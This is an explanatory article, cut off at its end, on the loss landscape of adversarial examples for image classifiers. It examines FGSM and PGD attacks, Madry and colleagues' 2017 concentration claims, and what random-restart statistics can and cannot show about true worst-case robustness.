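# Is the loss landscape of adversarial examples tractable? What similar loss values across attacks do and do not show

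## What problem does the attacker solve, and why was it expected to be hard?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed, within an agreed limit, so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. In the standard example, an image classifier correctly labels a photograph of a pig, then labels it "airliner" once an attacker has added a faint pattern of noise. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named the phenomenon in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They produced such an image for every sample they tried, on every network they studied. These failures also occur outside the laboratory. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) cite altered images that made autonomous vehicles swerve into oncoming lanes and made classifiers read stop signs as speed-limit signs. Nobody had solved the problem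 as of March 2026, when Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, judged neural networks still nowhere near as robust as human vision.

The main defence is adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the network throughout training and teaches it the right answer on the attacked images. For this to work as intended, the developer has to find the most damaging change to each image, and repeat the search as the network's weights shift. If a search that uses little compute reliably gets close to the most damaging change, a network that withstands the search is robust. Otherwise, the network may only look robust, and the developer has no obvious way of noticing.

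### The attacker's objective

The perturbation set contains all the changes the attacker may make. Most research uses a box, which means the attacker may raise or lower each pixel by at most ε (epsilon), independently of the others. For CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, the usual limit is 8/255, or 8 steps on the 256-step brightness scale. *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks* (Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2018) lists other choices, including a limit on the straight-line (Euclidean) distance between the original and altered images, and small rotations. None of these captures everything a human would regard as "the same picture". The box is popular because it is easy to define and search.

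The attacker also needs a measure of damage. A classifier computes one score per class, the logits, and outputs the class with the highest score. The softmax function converts the scores into probabilities, and the cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the true class:

```
loss = −log( exp(score of true class) / sum over all classes of exp(score) )
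```

The loss is close to zero when the network is confident and right, and it grows without limit as the probability of the true class approaches zero. The logit margin is a simpler measure. It is the true class's score minus the highest score of any other class, so the network is wrong when the margin is negative.

A higher loss usually means a smaller margin, but not always. With only two classes, the loss equals log(1 + e^(−margin)), so each determines the other. With ten classes, an image with a loss below log 2 (about 0.69) is always classified correctly and one with a loss above log 10 (about 2.30) is always misclassified, but between those values either can happen. Two attacks can therefore reach the same loss on the same image even though only one of them has fooled the network.

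Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put attack and defence into one formula, borrowed from the older field of robust optimisation:

```
min over θ  of  E(x,y) [  max over δ in S  of  L(θ, x + δ, y)  ]
```

Here θ is the network's weights, x an image, y its true label, δ the perturbation, S the set of allowed perturbations, L the loss, and E the average over the data. In the inner maximisation, the attacker holds the weights fixed and looks for the allowed perturbation that gives the highest loss on a single image. In the outer minimisation, the developer chooses weights that make this worst-case loss small on average.

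In practice, the developer alternates between using an attack to perturb an image and taking an ordinary training step that adjusts the weights to lower the loss on that image. Danskin's theorem justifies this alternation when the attack has found the exact maximum and the loss is smooth enough, but neither condition strictly holds for these networks.

### One step, then many

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is the simplest serious attempt at the inner maximisation. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, derived it by pretending that the loss is a straight slope around the image. The gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which the standard backpropagation algorithm computes cheaply, gives the steepness of that slope for each pixel. On a straight slope the pixels do not interact, so the best move for each is to go as far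 as the box allows in whichever direction raises the loss:

```
x_adv = x + ε · sign(gradient of L with respect to x)
```

Only the sign of each pixel's gradient matters, because even a pixel with a small gradient contributes most when it moves the full distance ε. These contributions add up, so if a linear model has n weights of average size m, the attack shifts its score by ε·m·n. That shift can be large even when ε is too small to see on a single pixel. For logistic regression, a linear classifier with two classes, FGSM gives the true worst case. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s with a 1.6% error rate, and FGSM at ε = 0.25 (on pixels running from 0 to 1) raised it to 99%. For a deep network, FGSM only approximates the worst case, but at the same ε it fooled one of their deeper networks on 89.4% of test digits.

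Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and recomputes the slope before each one. The attacker increases the loss, but the method is called "descent" because this is the same as decreasing the negative of the loss. For the box, the procedure is as follows.

1. **Random start.** Draw a perturbation δ at random from the box, each pixel's change lying somewhere between −ε and ε.
2. **Gradient.** Compute the gradient of the loss at x + δ, with the weights fixed.
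3. **Sign.** Keep only the sign of each entry, +1 or −1.
4. **Step.** Add α times these signs to δ, where the step size α is usually well below ε.
5. **Projection.** If any pixel's change now exceeds ε in either direction, cut it back to the limit. Then return to line 2.

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) had already used lines 2 to 5 in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, starting from the unaltered image, under the name "basic iterative method". The random start guards against a problem described in the tutorial chapter *From adversarial examples to training robust models*. A network that is always trained on attacks from the same starting point can learn a loss surface that is flat exactly there and steep a short distance away.

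Mądry and colleagues trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, using 40 attack steps of size 0.01 inside a box with ε = 0.3. These steps can move a pixel by at most 0.4, but the box is 0.6 wide, so the starting point limits where the attack can end.

### A landscape with two peaks

A network small enough to work by hand shows what can go wrong. Take an image of two pixels, both at 0.5, and let ε = 0.1. The network has two hidden units of the common ReLU type, which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise:

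```
h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 0.9)
h2 = ReLU(0.9 − x1 − x2)
score of true class  = 2
score of other class = 5·h1 + 30·h2
```

On the clean image, h1 is 0.1 and h2 is 0, so the scores are 2 and 0.5. The margin is 1.5, the loss is 0.201, and the network classifies the image correctly. We then run PGD from two starting points with a step size of 0.05.

| Step | Run A: perturbation | Run A: loss | Run B: perturbation | Run B: loss |
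|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0.03, −0.04) | 0.192 | (−0.09, −0.03) | 0.220 |
| 1 | (0.08, 0.01) | 0.300 | (−0.10, −0.08) | 0.913 |
| 2 | (0.10, 0.06) | 0.403 | (−0.10, −0.10) | 1.313 |
| 3 | (0.10, 0.10) | 0.474 | (−0.10, −0.10) | 1.313 |

Run A brightens both pixels until it reaches a corner of the box. The margin there is still 0.5, so the network is still right and the attack has failed. Run B darkens both pixels until it reaches the opposite corner, where the margin is −1. That corner is an adversarial example, and Run A moved away from it even as its loss steadily increased.

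The input loss landscape is the loss as a function of the perturbation, with the weights fixed. A local maximum is a perturbation whose loss is at least as high as that of any allowed perturbation near it, and a global maximum has a loss at least as high as any in the whole box. Both runs ended at local maxima, but only Run B's is global. A maximum's basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which an attack ends at that maximum. Here the two basins meet along the line where the pixels sum to 0.9, which is where the loss is lowest. This line cuts off a triangle covering one eighth of the box, which is Run B's basin, so seven in eight random starts lead to the failed attack. FGSM also fails, because the slope at the clean image points towards Run A's corner. Taking more steps or smaller steps would not make Run A succeed.

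None of this can happen on a concave function, one whose value midway between any two points is never below the average of its values at those points. On a concave landscape every local maximum is global, and gradient ascent with suitable steps approaches it from any start. The toy landscape is not concave, because the clean image lies midway between the two corners and its loss of 0.201 is far below the corners' average loss of 0.894.

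### Why researchers linearised

We cannot draw such a picture for a real network. An MNIST digit has 784 pixels, so its box has 2^784 corners, roughly 10^236, and the worst perturbation need not lie at a corner. Random sampling does not help much either. Szegedy and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 1 to MNIST digits, which made them hardly readable, and a network still classified 51% of them correctly. Distortions of about 0.06, chosen by optimisation against the network, reduced its accuracy to zero. The damaging directions are rare, and finding them requires a search that uses the network.

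Researchers were pessimistic about that search from the beginning. Szegedy and colleagues posed the task in reverse, asking for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label, and called solving it exactly "a hard problem". They settled for L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimiser, and noted that their procedure would be exact for convex losses but only approximate for neural networks. Shaham, Yamada and Negahban (2015), in *Understanding Adversarial Training*, used essentially the min-max objective above and called the exact inner maximiser "intractable in general". Huang, Xu and colleagues (2015), in *Learning with a Strong Adversary*, reached the same objective and also found the inner problem hard in general. Both groups replaced the loss or the network's output with a linear approximation around the image, which gives a formula for the answer. For the box, the formula uses the sign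 of the gradient. For a limit on Euclidean distance, it uses the gradient itself, scaled to length. For a limit on the total change across pixels, it changes only the most sensitive pixel.

Researchers also linearised to save computation. Each step of an attack needs a forward and a backward pass through the network, about as much computation as an ordinary training step. Shaham and colleagues expected their single step to double the training time, and a seven-step attack multiplies it by about eight. Unlike the first reason to linearise, this one doesn't concern the shape of the loss landscape. A researcher who believed that gradient ascent would find excellent maxima might still have decided that it took too much computation.

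The weakness of linearising became clear at scale. Kurakin and colleagues trained a large classifier on ImageNet, a benchmark of everyday photographs, using one-step attacks. Its accuracy against one-step attacks of size 8 (out of 255) was 74.5%, close to its 77.6% on clean images. Against a multi-step attack of the same size, with each step aimed at the class the network considered least likely, accuracy fell to 3.0%. The network had learned to withstand one method of search, but many adversarial examples remained inside the box. They also tried the obvious remedy, training on multi-step attacks, but found that it required a lot of computation and reported no gain in robustness, suggesting that much larger models might be necessary.

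*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) still describes the inner problem as nonconcave for most modern function classes, and researchers outside image work now also worry that the search will get stuck. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) presents a method for interpreting a language model's weights that carries one set of adversarial values from batch to batch during training. Because training might trap that adversary in a local extremum, the researchers evaluate with fresh adversaries and give them more steps.

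### Three senses of "tractable"

Mądry and colleagues contradicted this pessimism when they restarted PGD from many random points and concluded that the inner problem was "tractable after all". But "tractable" can mean at least three things.

Computer scientists normally use "tractable" in the **worst-case sense**, meaning that some algorithm solves the problem for every network and every input in time that grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem. Hardness proofs for ReLU networks rule this out unless P = NP. However, those proofs concern the hardest possible networks, and training may never produce one. PGD can also fail on problems that are easy to solve exactly. Checking both sides of one line solves the two-pixel problem, but PGD fails on it from most starting points.

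The problem is **tractable in practice on trained networks** if a search using a practical amount of computation gets close to the true maximum on the networks people train, for most of the inputs they care about. This is an empirical claim, and the evidence is lopsided because the loss an attack reaches is only a lower bound on the maximum. For the same reason, as Salvatore and colleagues point out, the share of images that survive an attack is only an upper bound on robust accuracy, the share for which no adversarial example exists. Mądry and colleagues qualified their conclusion with "at least from the perspective of first-order methods", meaning attacks that use only loss values and gradients. That is a weaker claim than closeness to the true maximum, since all such methods might miss the same peak.

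For training, the problem is tractable enough if a developer can find perturbations that push the weights in a useful direction, even if their loss is well below the maximum. *From adversarial examples to training robust models* rules out exact solvers inside the training loop, because each pass over each image would require solving an integer program with as many variables as the network has hidden units. It recommends PGD on practical grounds, since training seems to work better when the inner maximisation is better. Whether an attack is good enough has to be judged from the trained network, and the ImageNet result shows that one linear step can be too weak. PGD could be good enough for training and still miss much higher losses on particular images, which would make it unreliable for certifying the trained network.

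## What did the 2017 experiments measure and claim?

To support their conclusion, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from many random starting points on a handful of test images and recorded where it ended. They also attacked whole test sets and counted how many images their networks still classified correctly. They revised the paper several times up to 2019, and a few of the findings below appear only in later versions.

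### Networks and runs

For MNIST, they used a small network with two convolutional layers (32 and 64 filters) and a fully connected layer of 1,024 units. For CIFAR-10, they used a residual network, a common type of deep image classifier, and a version of it with layers ten times as wide. They trained some networks on ordinary images ("standard" networks) and others on PGD examples to compare their loss landscapes. The standard MNIST network classified 99.2% of clean test digits correctly, but only 6.4% after an FGSM attack at ε = 0.3. The accuracy of the wide standard CIFAR-10 network fell from 95.2% to 3.5% under 20 steps of PGD at ε = 8/255.

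Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from starting points drawn uniformly from the box around a test image. For five images from each dataset, they plotted the loss over 100 steps for 20 runs per image. The loss rose in much the same way from every start and soon levelled off. They then ran PGD from 100,000 starting points around each of five images per dataset, until the loss stopped rising. The final losses formed a narrow cluster without outliers. Because the frequencies were plotted on a logarithmic scale, even a few unusual runs among the 100,000 should have been visible.

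The loss climbed to near 100 on the standard networks, which means they gave the true class a probability of about 10^-43. It stayed much lower on the adversarially trained networks, in single digits for MNIST and mostly below 3 for CIFAR-10. For one CIFAR-10 image, the plotted losses are around 0.2 to 0.3, so the network still gave the true class a probability of roughly 75% to 80% under attack.

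This difference affects what "concentrated" can mean. On a standard network, it hardly matters whether a run ends at a loss of 80 or 100, since the network is confidently wrong either way. On an adversarially trained network, many runs end close to the range from 0.69 to 2.30, where the loss alone does not determine whether a ten-class network is right. The MNIST histograms plot both networks on one axis from 0 to 160, and the range from 0.69 to 2.30 takes up only 1% of it. The histograms are therefore good evidence that no run found a much higher loss, but they can't show whether some runs fooled the network while others failed. Mądry and colleagues gave no numerical measure of the spread, but described the 20-run plots as "fairly clustered, especially on CIFAR10", which suggests that the MNIST runs agreed less closely.

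### Many peaks of similar height

Mądry and colleagues checked whether the losses were similar simply because every run had reached the same maximum. They measured the Euclidean distance between every pair of end points and the angle between the two perturbations. The distances were close to those between random points in the box, and the angles were close to 90 degrees. For MNIST, ignoring the limits of the pixel range, the typical distance between two random points is ε·√(2n/3) with n = 784 pixels, or about 6.9 in a box whose longest diagonal is 16.8. With so many pixels, two random perturbations are also nearly always within a few degrees of perpendicular. Two runs on the same image therefore ended about as far apart, and in directions about as different, as their random starting points.

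Points that far apart could still lie on a single long ridge. In later versions of the paper, Mądry and colleagues also reported the loss along the straight line between two maxima. It was convex, highest at the ends and lower by a constant factor in the middle, so these landscapes are not concave. A curved path between the maxima might avoid the dip, but they did not report searching for one.

Even so, the loss stayed considerably higher along the whole line than at a random point in the box. In the two-pixel example from the previous section, by contrast, the line between the two corners passes through the point with the lowest loss in the box.

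Some of the adversarial perturbations also had a negative inner product with the gradient at the clean image. The inner product multiplies each pixel's change by the slope for that pixel and adds up the results, which gives the change in loss that a linear approximation predicts. A linear approximation would therefore predict a lower loss at these points, even though they are adversarial. Run B in the two-pixel example ended at such a point. The correlation between perturbation and gradient also weakened as the perturbations grew. Mądry and colleagues used these observations to argue against a then-recent proposal that a linear subspace, roughly a flat slice through the space of images, captures the structure of adversarial examples. The observations also help explain why a single linear step can miss much of the possible increase in loss when ε is large.

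The researchers found many separate peaks of similar height in the loss landscape, which reminded them of a folklore belief about the minima that ordinary training finds in weight space.

### Four claims

The step from "the peaks PGD finds have similar heights" to "we can train robust networks" involves four claims, which need different evidence:

1. **Concentration claim.** PGD runs from random starts end at similar loss values.
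2. **First-order claim.** No other first-order attack finds a much higher loss than PGD.
3. **Near-optimality claim.** The loss PGD reaches is close to the true maximum over the perturbation set.
4. **Training claim.** Training on PGD examples lowers the true worst-case loss.

Mądry and colleagues tested the concentration claim, but ran their 100,000 restarts on only five images per dataset. They stated the first-order claim as a conjecture, writing that an attacker who uses only gradients of the loss "will not find significantly better local maxima than PGD". They therefore called PGD a "universal" first-order adversary, meaning that a network that withstands PGD should withstand every other first-order attack. They suggested the near-optimality claim in some places and disclaimed it in others. For the training claim, they measured the loss on PGD examples and inferred that the worst-case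 loss was falling too.

They acknowledged the main gap in their argument, which is that their exploration does not rule out "some isolated maxima with much larger function value". They replied that such maxima must be hard to find with first-order methods, because even a large number of restarts had not found one. This supports at most the claim about first-order methods, and it assumes that other first-order methods would search roughly the same regions as PGD.

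Mądry and colleagues compared security against first-order attacks to security in cryptography. Modern cryptographers usually consider only attackers limited to polynomial time, and accept that an attacker with unlimited time could succeed. Mądry and colleagues proposed limiting the attacker to first-order methods instead of limiting computing time, on the grounds that nobody yet understood the computational complexity of many machine-learning problems. They argued that this limit covers current practice, since researchers solve the vast majority of optimisation problems in machine learning with first-order methods. They expected the guarantee to be stronger against attackers who cannot see the network's weights or gradients.

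The comparison with cryptography helps separate "no adversarial example exists" from "no realistic attacker will find one", but it is less exact than it appears. A first-order attacker with unlimited time could evaluate the loss on a fine grid covering the whole box and eventually find the highest peak, so the conjecture also needs a limit on computation, which the paper does not specify. Cryptographers also define their class of attackers to cover every efficient algorithm, including ones nobody has invented, whereas the landscape experiments tried a single algorithm from many starting points.

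### Accuracy under attack

The second set of results tests the conjecture more broadly. Mądry and colleagues trained networks against PGD, with 40 steps for MNIST and 7 for CIFAR-10, and then attacked them in other ways. The table lists white-box attacks, where the attacker has full access to the network. A targeted attack tries to make the network predict a particular wrong class. The Carlini–Wagner (CW) loss replaces cross-entropy with a difference between logits.

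| Attack | MNIST accuracy (ε = 0.3) | CIFAR-10 accuracy (ε = 8/255) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | – | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | – | 45.8% |
| PGD, 40 steps, 1 start | 93.2% | – |
| PGD, 100 steps, 1 start | 91.8% | – |
| PGD, 40 steps, 20 starts | 90.4% | – |
| PGD, 100 steps, 20 starts | 89.3% | – |
| Targeted PGD, 40 steps, 1 start | 92.7% | – |
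| PGD on the CW loss | 94.0% (40 steps) | 46.8% (30 steps) |

The experiments also included transfer attacks, which compute the perturbation on a different network and then apply it to the one being tested. These reduced accuracy less, leaving it at 95.4% or higher on MNIST and 64.2% or higher on CIFAR-10.

These are large gains over the standard networks, and no attack in the table causes a collapse. But the table is narrower evidence for the first-order claim than the paper's phrase "a wide range of other attacks" suggests. Every white-box attack in it is either a single gradient step or PGD with different settings or a different loss. The results show that such variations make a modest difference, but they provide little evidence about first-order methods that search differently, which other researchers later tried on the same networks.

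The MNIST column also seems to conflict with the concentration claim. If all runs end at similar losses, a second run should add little to the first. Yet increasing the attack from 40 steps and one start to 100 steps and 20 starts lowered accuracy from 93.2% to 89.3%. Excluding the 1.2% of the 10,000 test digits that the network got wrong without any attack, the weaker attack fooled it on about 560 digits and the stronger one on about 950, or 70% more.

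Part of the explanation is that longer runs raise the loss further. With one start, going from 40 to 100 steps lowered accuracy by 1.4 percentage points, so for some digits the loss had not quite levelled off after 40 steps. Restarts had a larger effect. With 40 steps, going from one start to 20 lowered accuracy by 2.8 points.

Restarts can matter this much even when the losses are close together, because accuracy depends on a threshold. Suppose the runs on one digit end with losses between 0.6 and 0.8, and only one wrong class is a serious competitor. The network is then wrong once the loss exceeds about 0.69, so some runs succeed and others fail. All of them would look identical on an axis from 0 to 160. An attack with restarts also counts as successful if any of its runs succeeds. If each run had an independent 5% chance of fooling the network on the digit, there would be a 64% chance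 that at least one of 20 runs succeeded.

The drop could just as well come from losses that vary too much to call concentrated. The paper can't settle which explanation is right, because it reports accuracies for the whole test set but loss distributions for only a few images. The drop does rule out the strongest reading of the concentration claim, that any one run is as good as the best of many. A single run may give a good estimate of the highest loss PGD will reach and still be a poor guide to which images stay correctly classified under attack.

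The effect appeared in more than one network. In *MNIST challenge*, Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) invited other researchers to attack a separately trained MNIST network whose weights they at first kept secret. In their own tests, 100-step PGD reduced its accuracy to 92.52% with one start and 89.62% with 50 restarts, and later attacks reduced it to 88.00%. On the CIFAR-10 leaderboard in *CIFAR10 challenge* (2017), 20-step PGD reduced accuracy to 47.04% with one start and 45.21% with 10 restarts. The smaller drop from adding restarts is consistent with the remark that runs clustered most tightly on CIFAR-10, but the comparison is rough because the MNIST attack used five times as many restarts and steps.

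### How close to the true maximum?

The promised guarantee depends on the near-optimality claim. If the true worst-case loss on an image is small enough, no allowed perturbation can fool the network, but the loss under PGD is only a lower bound on that worst-case loss.

The researchers varied in how strongly they claimed that PGD finds near-maximal loss. In the 2018 conference version, Mądry and colleagues wrote that PGD reliably produces examples of "(near) maximal loss". In an appendix to the same paper, they acknowledged that they could not compute global maximisers, because PGD converges to local maxima. In his slides for the talk *Adversarial Robustness via Optimization Lens*, Mądry took the concentrated loss values to suggest that the maxima were close to the global ones. On a later slide, he warned that they had checked the reliability of their attacks only from the first-order perspective,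 and that much better maxima might exist beyond the reach of first-order methods. None of their landscape experiments compared the loss PGD reached with a known maximum, so the 2017 evidence for this claim is indirect.

Mądry and colleagues later reported a case in which PGD had greatly overestimated a network's robustness. The 2018 version reported that the MNIST network had good accuracy even against perturbations with a Euclidean length of 4.5, although it had trained only against perturbations within the box. The 2019 revision withdrew this claim. Perturbations of that size can change which digit a person sees, so the network was unlikely to be so robust. A decision-based attack, which uses the network's predictions but no gradients, showed that it was significantly more fragile than PGD had suggested.

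They suspected the network's first layer. Training had left only 3 of its 32 filters in use, each with a single non-zero weight, and such a filter passes a pixel on only if it is brighter than some threshold. Below the threshold the output is constant, so the gradient is zero and gives PGD no direction to follow. When each pixel can change by at most 0.3, this protection is partly real, because a pixel more than 0.3 below the threshold can't reach it. A limit on Euclidean length lets an attacker change a few pixels by much more than 0.3, but the gradient doesn't indicate that doing so would help.

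This failure counts against a general form of the first-order claim, because the decision-based attack needs less information than PGD and any first-order attacker could have run it. It occurred on a perturbation set that the network never trained on, so it does not refute the results for the box.

### From PGD loss to worst-case loss

The loss on PGD examples fell steadily during training, which is the direct evidence for the training claim. The MNIST network and the wide CIFAR-10 network eventually classified every attacked training image correctly. Mądry and colleagues took this as a sign that the landscape was tractable. They also saw no benefit in restarting PGD several times for each training batch, since every image gets a new random start the next time it is used.

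Their own FGSM experiments show that this evidence is weak when taken alone. A wide CIFAR-10 network trained on FGSM examples correctly classified 95.1% of FGSM-attacked test images and 90.3% of clean ones, but 0.0% of images attacked with seven steps of PGD. FGSM produces such a restricted set of perturbations that the network had overfitted to them, a more extreme case of the ImageNet failure described earlier.

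The PGD-trained networks kept most of their accuracy under a stronger attack. When the attacker used 20 steps instead of the 7 used in training, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 50.0% to 45.8%, and changing the loss function did not lower it further. A network that had only learned to resist one particular attack would probably have done much worse. The tests all used the same family of attacks, but they make it likely that PGD training removed many adversarial examples that FGSM training had left.

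Network size also affects the results of PGD training, so a poor result doesn't necessarily mean that the search failed. On CIFAR-10, the final training loss on PGD examples was 1.11 for the narrower network and 0.0218 for the wide one. With PGD training, the smallest MNIST networks assigned every image to the same class, although ordinary training could make them accurate.

Mądry and colleagues used Danskin's theorem to connect the two losses in theory, although its conditions were not met. The conference version also cites one piece of evidence that does not depend on PGD. A separate study of provable adversarial examples found that Mądry and colleagues' training had made a network more robust to any attack within the box.

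## What can similar losses from random restarts show?

Mądry and colleagues concluded that much higher maxima, if they exist, are hard to find with first-order methods, because 100,000 restarts had not found one. With the image, network and attack settings fixed, PGD's end point depends only on its starting point, so each random restart is an independent draw from the same distribution of final losses. The chance that every restart misses a much higher maximum can therefore be calculated from the number of restarts and the fraction of starting points that lead to that maximum.

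### How small a basin can restarts miss?

Suppose a higher maximum has a basin of attraction containing a fraction p of all starting points. One run misses it with probability 1 − p, and n runs all miss it with probability (1 − p)^n. In the two-pixel example, the better basin covered one eighth of the box, so 20 runs would all miss it with probability (7/8)^20, or about 7%.

For a real network we don't know p, but we can ask how large it could be if n runs have all missed. Setting the probability of missing to 5% gives:

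```
(1 − p)^n = 0.05
n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3
p ≈ 3/n        (because ln(1 − p) ≈ −p when p is small)
```

With 100,000 restarts, this limit is 0.003% of the box. If the basin were larger than that, the probability that at least one run would have found it is above 95%. The limit applies to the combined basins of all the much higher maxima, because a run that reached any of them would have been an outlier. With the 20 runs per image in the smaller experiment, the limit is about 14% of the box.

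A high-dimensional box can easily contain basins smaller than the 0.00003 limit. Suppose that PGD reaches the higher maximum only if the random start changes 20 particular pixels in the right direction, brightening the ones that need brightening and darkening the others. Each pixel has a 50% chance of starting correctly, so p is (1/2)^20, or about one in a million. The chance that 100,000 restarts find the maximum is then only about 9%.

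| Pixels that must start with the right sign | Fraction of starts in the basin | Chance that 100,000 restarts find it | Restarts needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | over 99.99% | 3,100 |
| 15 | 1 in 33,000 | 95% | 98,000 |
| 20 | 1 in 1 million | 9% | 3.1 million |
| 25 | 1 in 34 million | 0.3% | 100 million |
| 30 | 1 in 1.1 billion | 0.01% | 3.2 billion |

An MNIST digit has 784 pixels, and 100,000 random restarts can't reliably find a basin once reaching it depends on the starting signs of about 2% of those pixels. Each additional pixel doubles the number of restarts needed.

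The rule about signs is an assumption, and real networks may be easier to search. If 15 of the 20 pixels start with the correct sign, the gradient may push the other five the right way, which would make the basin much larger. The calculation shows that the restarts can't rule out small basins, but it doesn't estimate how often they occur.

Trained networks can contain very rare failures, though. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) studied a network that predicts from six inputs whether two cars will collide. The network was small enough for exact methods to show that 172 of the 500 properties tested could fail. Random sampling, with 10 billion inputs per property, found no failure for 8 of the 172. A guided search, which repeatedly keeps the tenth of its samples closest to failing and explores around them, found a failure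 for all 172. A typical run took about 3 seconds, compared with 3 minutes for random sampling.

Webb and colleagues drew random samples without taking gradient steps, so their experiment does not measure the basins of PGD. A basin can be far larger than the region where the network fails, because gradient steps can move an attack into that region from far outside it. The experiment does show that a better search can be more effective than billions of extra random draws.

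The fraction p also depends on how the attacker draws the starting points. Uniformly random starts are far apart as images, but a network's outputs for them may be almost identical. In *Diversity Can Be Transferred*, Tashiro, Song and Ermon (2020) found that the average distance between an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network's outputs at two uniformly random starts was 0.38. They then chose a random direction in logit space and took two gradient steps to move the network's output in that direction before starting PGD. This raised the average distance to 6.41.

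With 20 restarts and the same total computation, these more varied starts lowered accuracy on Mądry and colleagues' public CIFAR-10 network from 46.06% to 44.45%, which means that about 160 of the 10,000 test images had adversarial examples that 20 uniform restarts had missed. On MNIST, accuracy fell only from 90.31% to 90.21%. The CIFAR-10 change is modest, but the 3/n limit applies only to the distribution of starting points that the attacker used.

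### Distances and angles in high dimensions

The end points were far apart and almost at right angles to each other, but unrelated points in high dimensions nearly always are, so this does not show that the runs explored the box thoroughly. The angle between two random directions in d dimensions averages 90 degrees, with a standard deviation of roughly 1/√d radians. That is about 2 degrees for MNIST's 784 pixels and 1 degree for the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image.

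Cai, Fan and Jiang (2013), in *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres*, also derived the likely size of the smallest angle among many random directions. By their formula, the closest of the roughly 5 billion pairs among 100,000 directions would typically be about 77 degrees apart in 784 dimensions and between 83 and 84 degrees apart in 3,072. An attacker could collect 100,000 perturbations, no two pointing in similar directions, and still have tried almost none of the possible combinations of signs.

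If the loss were linear, every run would end at the same corner of the box and the angles would be zero. Angles near 90 degrees show that the runs reached different places, but not how much of the box they covered. They would not reveal the 20 special pixels either. If two runs end at corners of an MNIST box at right angles to each other, reversing 20 pixels in one of them changes the angle by at most about 3 degrees, which is close to the normal variation.

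The Good–Turing estimate, developed by I. J. Good and Alan Turing, measures how much a sample has missed. It puts the chance that the next draw gives a new outcome at the share of draws so far whose outcome occurred exactly once. *An interpretable Good–Turing restart criterion for k-means++* (Cordeiro de Amorim, 2026) uses it to decide when to stop restarting a standard method for sorting data into clusters. Different runs of that method often reach the same answer, so the estimate falls as runs accumulate. If no two PGD runs end at the same maximum, the estimate stays at 100%, and almost every further run will find a new maximum. Restarts can then show the typical loss at these maxima, but they come nowhere near finding them all.

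An invented loss landscape shows how far the typical local maximum can be below the highest one. The input has 784 pixels, and each pixel changes by uε, where u is between −1 and 1. The loss is the average of the pixels' contributions, which are 3u² when u is positive and u² when it is negative. PGD pushes every u away from zero, to +1 if it started positive and to −1 if it started negative. Every corner of the box is a local maximum, and all the basins are the same size.

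A run's final loss is the average of 784 coin flips, each giving 1 or 3. Across runs, it has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.036, so the best of 100,000 runs will reach about 2.16. The true maximum is 3, at the corner where every pixel is at +1.

This landscape reproduces much of what Mądry and colleagues observed. The final losses form a narrow cluster without outliers, and the end points are far apart and nearly at right angles. Halfway between two end points, the loss dips to about 1, still above the average of 0.67 at a random point. Yet the true maximum is 50% higher than the loss a typical run reaches. The higher maxima aren't isolated. Roughly 10^231 corners have a higher loss than the best of the 100,000 runs, but they are only about one in 100,000 of all corners.

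Here the losses are similar because each one averages many independent choices, much as the share of heads in 784 coin tosses is nearly always close to half. Another simple attack could start from any end point, reverse one pixel at a time, keep each change that raised the loss, and reach the true maximum after at most 784 trials. Pixels in a real network interact, so its landscape won't be this simple. But the example shows that the observations about losses, angles and dips are compatible with a large gap between the losses PGD reaches and the true maximum.

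### What five images can support

The 100,000 restarts per image give precise information about the five images chosen from each dataset, but much less about the other test images. The same kind of calculation applies to images as to restarts. If a fraction q of images had widely scattered losses, five randomly chosen images would all have concentrated losses with probability (1 − q)^5.

The 3/n shortcut is inaccurate for so few images, so we use the exact 95% upper limit, 1 − 0.05^(1/n). *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) gives this formula for small medical trials in which no patient suffers a particular side effect. With n = 5, even if the images were a random sample, the results would be compatible with scattered losses on up to 45% of the test set. Bringing the limit below 1% would take 299 images, all with concentrated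 losses.

The experiment used 500,000 runs per dataset, and spreading them over more images would have addressed a broader question. With 500 runs on each of 1,000 images, the upper limit on the size of a missed basin would have risen to 0.6% of the box for any one image. But if the losses had looked concentrated for every image, the upper limit on the share of images with scattered losses would have fallen to 0.3%. Neither design provides evidence about other networks.

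Later work found networks on which the losses do scatter. In *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) ran PGD from 10,000 starts on individual MNIST digits. They trained one of the networks with clean logit pairing, a penalty that pushes the logits of different clean images closer together. On some digits, only a few starts led to a high loss. Increasing the number of starts from one to 10,000 lowered this network's accuracy on 1,000 test digits from 29.1% to 4.1%.

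On an adversarially trained network, the same increase lowered accuracy from 92.7% to 88.0%. A single run was therefore a much better guide for that network, which somewhat supports extending the concentration claim beyond five images. Even so, further runs found adversarial examples for about one in twenty of the digits that the network still classified correctly after the first run.

### Equal losses can hide different answers

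Similar losses don't guarantee similar predictions. The loss depends only on the probability of the true class, but the prediction also depends on how the network divides the remaining probability among the other classes. A ten-class network can therefore be right or wrong at any loss between ln 2 (0.69) and ln 10 (2.30). It is always right below that range, because the true class has more than half the probability, and always wrong above it, because the true class has less than a tenth and some other class must have more.

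The table gives four possible outputs of a ten-class network. In each case, the eight remaining classes share what is left equally.

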